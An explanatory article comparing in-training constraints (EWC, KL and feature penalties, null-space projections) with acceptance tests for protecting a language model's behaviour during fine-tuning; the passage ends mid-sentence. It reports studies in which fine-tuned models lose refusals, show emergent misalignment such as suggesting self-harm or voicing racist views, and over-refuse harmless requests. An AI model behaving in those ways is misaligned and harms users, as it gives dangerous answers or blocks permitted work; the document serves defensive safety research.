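# Constraining changes to a model's weights or testing them afterwards

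## How a model's weights are changed and where a safeguard can act

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers used in the multiplications and additions that turn its input into its output. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. Developers usually change the weights again after the main training run, to teach the model a new task, correct an outdated fact or remove an unwanted behaviour. Because all of the model's behaviours share the same weights, a change meant for one behaviour can disrupt others.

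Developers have two kinds of safeguards against this. An in-training constraint is a rule that limits which weight changes are possible or easy while the developer computes them. With an acceptance test, the developer trains freely, tests the result (the candidate), and then either adopts it or keeps the old model. A developer can use both.

### How developers change weights

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is. Language models usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

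The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight goes up. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning continues the process on new data after the model's main training.

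Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute. The most popular alternative that needs less is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the formula W′ = W + γBA, where W is one of the model's original weight matrices, B and A are two thin matrices, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. W doesn't change, so deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, which is useful if the update might be rejected. But LoRA is a weak safeguard by itself, because it restricts the form of the change without protecting any particular behaviour, and BA can still shift the output on every input.

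Sometimes the developer wants to change a single fact, say the name of a country's prime minister, and nothing else. The common recipe, as Liu, Liu and Li describe it in *BetaEdit* (2026), first locates a layer that seems to store the fact and then changes that layer's weight matrix W. The layer works roughly like a lookup table: a vector standing for the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector carrying the information (the value) comes out. The columns of K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values of the new facts. K₀ and V₀ hold keys and values for what the model already knows. The editor looks for the change Δ that minimises

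$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The left-hand term inserts the new facts, the right-hand term preserves the old ones, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. A direct formula gives the best Δ.

A side effect is any change in behaviour other than the one the developer wanted. After an edit to the name of one country's prime minister, a model might also give the new name as the leader of a neighbouring country, or a model fine-tuned on arithmetic might get worse at French. For safety, the worrying cases involve a model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The training loss covers only the new task, so it can fall while the refusals disappear.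 Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

No developer can compare two models on every possible input, so both families of safeguards rely on a reference set, the examples on which the developer wants to preserve the old behaviour. Whether that behaviour counts as preserved depends on how the developer measures it.

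KL divergence compares the two models' output probabilities. For an input x,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the old model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the new one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Swapping the two models gives about 0.31, so the direction matters. KL divergence is easy to use because it needs no answer key, but it can't distinguish an improvement from a loss.

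A negative flip does need an answer key. It is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of such items among those the old model got right:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \Pr[\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right}]$$

Average accuracy can hide negative flips, which are questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 85, the update could have added 13 correct answers and lost 8, a flip rate of 10% (8 of the original 80).

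Fisher information is about individual weights. It measures how strongly the output probabilities react to a small change in each one. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives it for weight i as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

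To estimate a weight's Fisher information, a developer takes an input from the old data, draws an output from the model's own probabilities, finds how steeply the log-probability of that output changes with the weight, squares the slope, and averages over many draws. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs is roughly half the sum of each weight's Fisher information times the square of its change. The developer can therefore compute the Fisher information once, on the old model, and use it to estimate how much changing each weight would alter the model's outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the best-known methods against forgetting, adds a sum of this form to the training loss.

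The null space concerns directions of change. For one layer it contains every weight change Δ that satisfies

$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

An update Δ confined to the null space of the reference inputs K₀ does not change the outputs on those inputs, since (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀ = WK₀. *EvoEdit* (2025) uses this identity to show that such an update preserves the stored key-value pairs. Real reference sets are usually so varied that only a zero update leaves their outputs exactly unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, practical methods instead use directions in which the reference outputs barely change.

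### The two families stated formally

Let θ₀ be the old weights, R the reference set, and d(θ, θ₀; R) the distance that behaviour on R has moved by whichever measure the developer picks. An in-training constraint turns the update into

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\theta,\theta_0;R)\le\varepsilon$$

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) poses model editing in this form, where d is the change in loss on the reference data and ε is a small tolerance. Enforcing the limit exactly is hard for a large model, so developers use easier versions. A penalty adds d to the loss, giving L_task + λd, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the unwanted change. A projection removes the part of the update that would alter outputs on the reference set. *FisherEdit* (2026) compares a standard editing objective, which penalises changes along the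 directions that preserved knowledge uses, with AlphaEdit, a widely used editing method that replaces this penalty with a null-space projection. A stricter version keeps the weights inside a certified region, a set of weight values that all provably satisfy a stated property.

With an acceptance test, the developer minimises L_task alone, obtains a candidate θ₁, and measures it:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases}\theta_1 & \text{if } d(\theta_1,\theta_0;R)\le\varepsilon\\ \theta_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

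Both statements use the same tolerance. In the constrained problem it shapes the search for new weights, while in the later test it applies only after the search is over. If the new model fails that test, the developer keeps the old model but has still paid for the training. Both approaches can also use the same measure. Earlier work reviewed in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) capped the negative flip rate as a condition on training, but the rate is just as easy to compute on a finished candidate.

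*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a fuller version of the acceptance test. The developer divides the evaluation into slices, such as languages or customer groups, and sets a tolerance for each in advance. The developer then runs the old model and the candidate on the same examples and releases the candidate only if no slice's performance drops by more than its tolerance. Otherwise the old model stays in service unchanged. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies the same rule to changes in an AI agent's prompts, memory and tools, while the model's weights stay fixed.

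Because a test uses a finite sample, the developer has to decide whether to release a candidate unless the data show harm, or only when the data rule harm out. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the true loss is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error of the measurement is 0.10. At the usual 5% significance level, the first rule releases this harmful candidate about 56% of the time, and the second releases it less than 0.1% of the time. The first rule also becomes easier to pass as measurement noise increases, which is a flaw in a safeguard.

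Refusing every change is safe under either family of methods, but useless. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed letting a learning algorithm return "No Solution Found" and fall back on the existing system when it lacks the data to meet its behavioural constraints. The paper acknowledges that an algorithm that always returned this answer would qualify as safe. Leaving the weights at θ₀ also trivially satisfies an in-training constraint. Any comparison of side effects therefore has to account for how much of the wanted change each method delivers.

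Some methods repair the weights after training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning and merging, and a projection applied to the finished update is another example. These methods belong to neither family because they change the candidate weights without deciding whether to accept them.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what each safeguard does. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results: output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1. The reference set has one input, (1, 0), on which the model correctly returns 1. On a new input, (1, 1), it returns 2, but the developer wants 3.

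Any change (Δ₁, Δ₂) with Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 1 makes the output for the new input equal 3. The smallest such change is (0.5, 0.5), and gradient descent finds it. With squared error as the loss, the gradient at the start is (−2, −2), so a single step of size 0.25 adds 0.5 to each weight. But this step also changes the reference output from 1 to 1.5.

Only the first weight affects the reference output. If the model's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher information on the reference input is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so an EWC-style penalty applies only to the first weight. With a penalty strength of 3, the developer minimises Δ₁² + Δ₂² + 3Δ₁², still subject to Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 1. The solution is Δ₁ = 0.2 and Δ₂ = 0.8, which changes the reference output by 0.2.

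A projection rules out changes to the first weight. The null space of the reference input consists of all changes of the form (0, Δ₂), so (0, 1) is the only solution. The reference output stays at 1.

Now suppose the developer tests each candidate and accepts a shift of at most 0.1 on the reference input.

| Update | Change in weights | Output on new input | Output on reference input | KL divergence on reference input | Test with tolerance 0.1 |
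|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | Reject |
| Penalty, strength 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.02 | Reject |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | Accept |

After a rejection, the weights go back to (1, 1) and the new input gives 2 again. The test has preserved the old behaviour but discarded the whole update. With a stronger penalty, the update would have passed the test, because the reference output moves by 1/(2 + λ) at strength λ, which is small enough when λ is 8 or more.

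Whether an update passes also depends on what the test measures. If a reference answer counts as correct when it is within 0.25 of 1, the free update causes a negative flip and the penalised update doesn't. A test that counted negative flips would therefore accept the penalised update, which the tolerance of 0.1 rejects.

### Where the two camps differ

The most practical disagreement is about wasted training. If a candidate fails its test, the developer has paid for training and has nothing to deploy, so it seems better to constrain the training to prevent damage. But a constraint can also block the change the developer wanted. Ikram and colleagues, who favour constraints, argue that the usual null-space projection restricts the edit more than preservation requires. Testing doesn't restrict the training, but it leaves the developer to choose only from the candidates that training happens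 to produce.

In the two-weight model, the projection looks perfect on the reference input, but it changes the output on some inputs outside the reference set more than the unconstrained update does. A test on that single reference input would not detect this. The camps disagree about which safeguard fails less badly on unfamiliar inputs, and about whether its protection lasts through the next update.

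Constraints and tests also differ in how people find out about a failure. Ikram and colleagues warn that an edit can appear to succeed while the model's general abilities get worse. A constraint with a poorly chosen reference set gives no sign of this, whereas a test at least produces a result that someone can read. But a damaged model can also pass a test, and the pass may discourage people from looking further.

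Finally, a developer could train against a measure and then judge the candidate by that same measure. Supporters of constraints can point out that this optimises directly for what matters. Supporters of testing worry that the result is then little evidence about anything else. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) describes a closely related problem, in which the same data are used both to pick the best of many candidates and to estimate its gain. The winner's score is then too high on average, and adding more candidates can make the overestimate larger.

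## The case for penalties during training

An acceptance test can reject a bad update but can't fix it, and training on some useful data would almost always produce an update that fails. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on school maths problems. The maths data contained nothing harmful, but the fine-tuned model complied with 66% of harmful requests. A test would reject this model and probably any other trained on the same data, so a customer who wanted a better maths model would never get one. A penalty changes the weights that training produces, so the customer may get a maths model that passes the test.

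Supporters also argue that prevention takes few resources. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the extra training compute for a penalty as negligible. Their most laborious method mixes selected safe examples into the training data. They estimate that selecting the examples would take about 0.7 GPU-hours for a provider whose 100 fine-tuning runs take about 80. They also think it is better never to create a broadly misaligned model than to correct one later. Their best training-time methods cut misaligned answers by about 95%, against about 85% in earlier work that steered a finished model. That comparison is loose because the models differed and because steering repairs a model rather than testing it. They also don't estimate what testing and retraining would require, so the claim that prevention takes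 fewer resources than detection still rests more on argument than on measurement.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the EWC penalty in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). A large network has many weight settings that do a task equally well, so some setting that solves the new task probably lies close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues define "close" by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data.

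Call the old task's data D_A and the new task's data D_B. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

On the right, log p(D_B | θ) is minus the loss on the new task, and log p(D_B) doesn't depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. The remaining term, log p(θ | D_A), is the log of the old task's posterior, which gives the probability of each weight setting given the old data. This posterior contains everything the old data can contribute, so a developer who had it could discard that data.

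Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian, a bell curve in as many dimensions as there are weights. The old weights θ* sit at its peak. The slope there is zero, so the first part of a Taylor expansion that matters is the quadratic one:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

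H measures how sharply the probability falls as the weights move in each direction. A sharp fall means that the old task depends heavily on that direction. EWC uses the Fisher information F in place of H. The two agree near a minimum of the loss, and F requires only first derivatives. F also never produces a negative penalty, which would reward moving the weights away from the old solution.

The full F has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, far too many to store. The shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, which gives the EWC loss:

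$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, and the strength λ is 1. Moving each weight by 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the penalty for the first and 0.005 for the second. The second weight would have to move by 1 to add 0.5.

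Uneven stiffness worked better than equal stiffness. In one experiment, a network learned to classify handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order, then the digits with a different fixed shuffle. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equally stiff springs on every weight reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. In a harder experiment, one network was trained on ten Atari games in turn, with a score of 1 per game for playing at human level or above. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several.

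The diagonal shortcut ignores how weights interact, so it can penalize changes by the wrong amount. In the earlier two-weight model with a reference input of (1, 1), the output is w₁ + w₂. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 shifts it by 0.2. The full Fisher matrix gives these changes penalties of 0 and 0.02. The diagonal version gives each a penalty of 0.01, which is too high for the harmless change and too low for the harmful one. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) reports that accounting for some interactions considerably improves accuracy, particularly on long sequences of tasks. For image-generating diffusion models, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes storing a single direction instead of the diagonal.

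Many implementations also take a second shortcut, which may matter more for safety. They use the correct answer recorded in the data instead of drawing outputs from the model's own probabilities. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that this version, called the empirical Fisher, gives very little weight to examples the model already handles well. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss has a slope of size 0.1 with respect to that answer's score, and EWC squares the slope to get 0.01. At a probability of 0.99, the square is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. If a model refuses a request with near certainty, that example would therefore add almost nothing to the protection of the refusal. Wiest's correction divides out the size of the slope, which raised accuracy by 2.00 points over EWC on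 ImageNet-R, an image-recognition benchmark (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Whether it would help as much with refusals is an open question.

Penalties also accumulate across tasks. If ten earlier tasks each hold a weight at the same old value, like springs of equal stiffness, an eleventh task with the same stiffness can move the weight only one-eleventh of the way to the new task's optimum. *NORACL* (2026) derives the general pattern for a simplified network of fixed size: the share of new information that EWC allows the network to learn shrinks as a power of the number of tasks so far. Developers can at least avoid counting old tasks twice by using a single running penalty for all past tasks, as *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) does with LoRA adapters.

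### Penalties on outputs and internal features

EWC penalises changes to a model's weights as a proxy for changes in its behaviour. A KL penalty constrains behaviour directly by adding λ times the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kaczér and colleagues measure the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, so the developer needs no old data. With LoRA, the developer also doesn't need to store a second model, because running the same text with the adapter switched off gives the original model's probabilities.

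If D_KL measures the divergence from the old model to the new one, minimising the training loss plus λD_KL is the same as training on a blend of the new answer and the old model's probabilities, with weights of 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ). If the old model gave the new answer almost no chance, the new model's probability for it that minimises this total is about 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 1. The same limit applies whether the new answer is a harmful reply or a fact the developer wanted to teach, which is the main objection to KL penalties.

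A feature penalty discourages changes to a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The idea is that two models can give the same answers to the training prompts but compute them differently, and then give different answers to other prompts. One version, LDIFS, adds the squared distance between the old and new activations at selected layers to the training loss. Kaczér and colleagues used every fifth layer. Alssum and colleagues' adaptation of Learning without Forgetting (LwF) does the same for the last layer only.

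Peng and colleagues argue that penalizing changes in activations isn't enough. A layer multiplies its input h by its weights W, so to a first approximation, ignoring the nonlinear step that follows, its output drifts by W₀Δh + ΔWh₀. A penalty on activations keeps Δh small on the reference prompts but doesn't limit ΔW, so the weight changes can still cause damage on other prompts. They therefore combine a feature penalty with a projection of the weight updates. Their penalty is also more selective. It applies to harmful prompts, and only to features tied to refusal, which they find with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many mostly inactive parts. Across three tasks, harmful responses from Llama-2-7B fell from an average of 52.5% after plain fine-tuning to 10.8%, while task accuracy stayed at 85%. The feature penalty alone also gave substantial protection,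 but less than the combination.

### What happened when researchers used these methods to preserve refusals

Alssum and colleagues ran the most direct test of EWC as a safety measure. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data for maths, film-review sentiment or programming. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the second is the score on the new task.

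| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF (last-layer feature penalty) | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER (penalty on stored outputs) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM (gradient projection) | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |

On maths, EWC prevented less than half of the damage, and on programming it prevented most of the damage but also more than half of the learning. Alssum and colleagues attribute these poor results to the known difficulty of balancing old and new skills in EWC. If their implementation used the empirical Fisher, the problem Wiest describes may also have contributed.

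Dark Experience Replay (DER) gave the best balance overall. It stores a few hundred unsafe prompts, along with the scores the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the squared distance from those scores during fine-tuning. The penalty therefore applies to the model's outputs on the prompts where the old behaviour matters. DER needs few examples. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, 50 stored examples held the attack success rate to 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for 250.

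Harmful data in the training set is a tougher problem, since the new task then contradicts the old behaviour directly. With 10% harmful data in the maths set, the attack success rate was 76.7% for plain fine-tuning, 2.3% for DER and 2.7% for LwF. At 20%, LwF collapsed to 55.6% while DER held at 3.5%. LwF compares activations on the user's own data, which gives it little to hold on to once much of that data is harmful. (Its attack rates at 10% are identical to its rates on clean data for all three tasks, which looks odd and may be a copying error.)

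DER's protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After fine-tuning on the partly harmful maths data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. Some of that over-refusal may come from the original safety training, which DER would preserve along with everything else.

### Penalties aimed at safety alone

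Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary is either too weak to preserve refusals or so strong that it blocks the new task, so they restrict the penalty to 50 tokens. To find these, they compare a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful prompts and keep the tokens whose probability safety training raised most. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens did not help.

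The method, PACT, also changes what the penalty compares the model with. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the original model predicts each token after reading the harmful text so far, which weakens its tendency to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the original model's predictions from a version of the text without the user's request. After plain fine-tuning on a maths dataset with 10% harmful data, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, complied with 94.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. PACT reduced this to 29.5%, still well above the original model's 7%, while maths accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.9%.

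Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one at a time on a news-classification task. With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, 73% of HarmBench requests succeeded. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens, the idea in the paper's title, lowered this only to 69%. Weighting the tokens by importance then lowered it to 51.5%, and removing the user's request from the comparison lowered it to 10.5%. Task accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3% throughout, so the whole-vocabulary penalty wasn't blocking the task at this strength, but it was too weak to stop most of the harmful requests.

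Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, narrow the penalty inside the model instead. They run 520 harmful prompts through it, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer, and average the difference in activations at each layer. This gives a safety direction Ŝ for each layer. During fine-tuning they penalise only movement along it:

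$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big((h_\ell-h_\ell^{\text{old}})\cdot\hat S_\ell\big)^2$$

Here h is a layer's activation, M is the set of layers the penalty covers, and γ is the penalty's strength. Activations can move freely in every other direction.

Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning data roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, from 10.0% to 20.3% in a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B version. With the penalty, the rates were 10.0% and 11.3%, but scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after fine-tuning without it. The evidence for the penalty is also narrow, because Zhu and colleagues found the original problem only in these two models. Similar fine-tuning of Gemma, Ministral and a 14B Qwen model didn't meet their criterion of worse safety with intact reasoning.

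A penalty can fail if it covers too few layers. Zhu and colleagues first applied the penalty to seven layers of the 3B model, and movement along the safety direction in those layers fell to almost nothing. The model stayed unsafe because the shift persisted in later layers that the penalty didn't cover. Safety recovered only after they extended the penalty to 14 layers. They noticed the problem by testing the finished model.

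### Emergent misalignment

A developer can list refusals in advance, but emergent misalignment is harder to guard against because the harm appears far from the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security holes. Kaczér and colleagues recount that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One answer suggested self-harm, and others expressed racist and sexist views. Other researchers have since caused emergent misalignment with much milder data, including unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in models as small as half a billion weights.

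One explanation is that fine-tuning may make the model forget its safety training. Another is that it may strengthen an "evil" persona that already exists as a direction in the activations. Soligo and colleagues argue that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming harmful in one narrow area. If so, penalising the plain size of the weight change could push training towards general harmfulness, which is a reason to penalise changes in behaviour instead.

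Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They asked the models 24 general questions and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers. These questions wouldn't reveal conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

The five interventions tested include the KL penalty and LDIFS. Persona steering adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training. The vector already supplies the bad trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Inoculation prompting does something similar with a prompt, telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The fifth intervention mixes in safe examples equal to 5% of the original data, chosen either at random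 or by a selection method. This method favours examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, and it leaves out refusals, which tended to make the trained model incoherent.

The table's two middle columns show the average reduction in misaligned answers across the four datasets, calculated from the reported scores. The last column shows the range of scores on a harmless task in which arithmetic operators change their meaning.

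| Intervention | Cut in misalignment, 7B | Cut in misalignment, 32B | Redefined operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30–38% |
| KL penalty | 91.5% | 93% | 0–1% |
| LDIFS | 2% | not reported | 29–38% |
| Persona steering | 96.6% | 98% | 32–39% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 80% | 34–38% |
| Random safe data | 87% | 82% | 29–38% |
| Selected safe data | 94.3% | 87% | 33–38% |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected safe data, which kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour in the training set. They treat keeping that behaviour as a sign that a method doesn't block learning in general. The KL penalty roughly halved the narrow behaviour for insecure code in the 7B model. But the ranking changed at 32B, where the KL penalty cut misalignment more than the selected data did, at least with 5% of data added. With the KL penalty, fewer than 3% of the 7B model's answers to the general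 questions were incoherent, compared with 11% to 15% with the selected data. All these scores come from single runs, so small gaps between methods mean little. LDIFS had little effect across a hundredfold range of strengths, possibly because even the strongest setting was too weak.

Only the KL penalty and LDIFS are strictly penalties. Mixing in data changes what the model learns from without limiting how far the model can move, so it isn't a constraint. But the distinction isn't always clear. Kaczér and colleagues also tried safe examples whose answers the original model had written. Training on such answers is, on average, the same as adding a KL penalty on those prompts, because the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence then differ only by a constant. This variant did about as well as random safe data, and in the 32B model the answers were far more coherent.

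### Does a KL penalty block learning?

The strongest evidence that a KL penalty can block intended learning comes from the tests with redefined operators. In one version, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 is 8. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three versions with changed meanings, while the model with the KL penalty scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training. With the usual meanings it did fine, at 48% against 37%. The penalty pulls the model toward its original answers on the same examples that teach the new meanings. Still, a total failure is surprising at a strength of 0.1, which by the blending arithmetic should leave most of the probability on the new answer. The failure may be due as much to this particular training run as to KL penalties in general.

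The KL penalty did not stop a model from learning to answer questions about a text in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that post-training data rarely includes. The original model scored 0%, plain fine-tuning raised this to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%. This result, too, comes from a single run, and when Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, they left out the KL penalty. But plain fine-tuning varied by only about 0.7 points between seeds, so the three-point difference is probably more than noise. The penalty probably interferes less with the Faroese task than with the redefined operators because the Faroese answers are passages from the text, which the original model had no particular reason to avoid, whereas the new arithmetic contradicts what it had learned. If most customers' tasks are more like the Faroese one,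 the objection that the penalty hinders learning is much weaker.

Reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training rewards the good ones, reverses the ranking between the KL penalty and persona steering. With plain reinforcement learning, a 3B model went from 66% to 91% on school maths, averaged over three seeds. With persona steering at the strength that worked best against emergent misalignment, it ended at 38%, worse than with no training. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers, and the evil vector makes those answers worse. The KL penalty lowered the score by about three points at strength 0.1 and by 12 at 0.3. At 1.0, the model again ended up worse than with no training.

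The right penalty strength depends on the training data. For insecure code in the 7B model, a KL penalty of only 0.03 cut misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. For bad legal advice, the same strength only cut them from 25% to 18%. A provider who doesn't know what customers will upload therefore can't pick one strength that suits all of them. Finding the right strength for each customer means training at several strengths and testing the results.

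## The case for projections that leave reference outputs unchanged

A penalty of any strength sacrifices some new learning or some old behaviour. Supporters of projections think developers can often avoid this trade-off. The inputs to a layer of a large model have thousands of dimensions, and the inputs behind the model's existing behaviour hardly use some of them. A weight change that acts only along those unused directions can be as large as the new task needs without altering the old outputs.

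### From a penalty to a projection

The idea is easiest to see in fact editing, where the developer changes one weight matrix W at a time. The usual editor, described earlier, balances the error on the new facts (K₁, V₁) against the error on the preserved ones (K₀, V₀). W already turns K₀ into V₀, so the preservation error is just ‖ΔK₀‖². With both errors weighted equally, the best change is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

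R is the gap between the values the developer wants and those the layer produces now. The term K₀K₀ᵀ shrinks the change in directions that the preserved keys use heavily, but some change usually remains, so each edit disturbs the old facts a little. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that editing methods usually put more weight on the new facts than on the old ones, and that the damage builds up over many edits until the model forgets facts and stops writing coherent sentences.

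AlphaEdit replaces Δ with ΔP, where P is a projector, a matrix that removes some directions and leaves the others alone. If PK₀ = 0, then ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ, however large. The update therefore always lies in the null space of the reference inputs, and the editor can drop the preservation term. P also removes every weighted sum of the columns of K₀, so any input whose key is such a sum keeps its old output at this layer, even if the input is outside the reference set. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a projection to protect more than the examples used to build it.

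The developer builds P in five steps:

1. Run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect their keys at the layer to be edited. These keys are the columns of K₀.
2. Multiply K₀ by its transpose to get the covariance matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. This is much smaller than K₀, because it is only as wide as one key.
3. Decompose the covariance matrix into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the squared components of the reference keys along that direction.
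4. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold, and make them the columns of a matrix Û.
5. Compute P = ÛÛᵀ.

The covariance matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has the same left null space as K₀. If a direction x satisfies xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then multiplying on the right by x gives ‖xᵀK₀‖² = 0, so xᵀK₀ is zero too. The projection P doesn't depend on the new facts, so the developer can compute it once per layer and reuse it for every edit.

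Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues set the threshold in step 4 at 0.01. This makes the preservation approximate. The total squared change in the layer's outputs on the reference keys can be up to 0.01 times the squared size of the update, so a large enough edit still has side effects.

With the projector in place, AlphaEdit minimises

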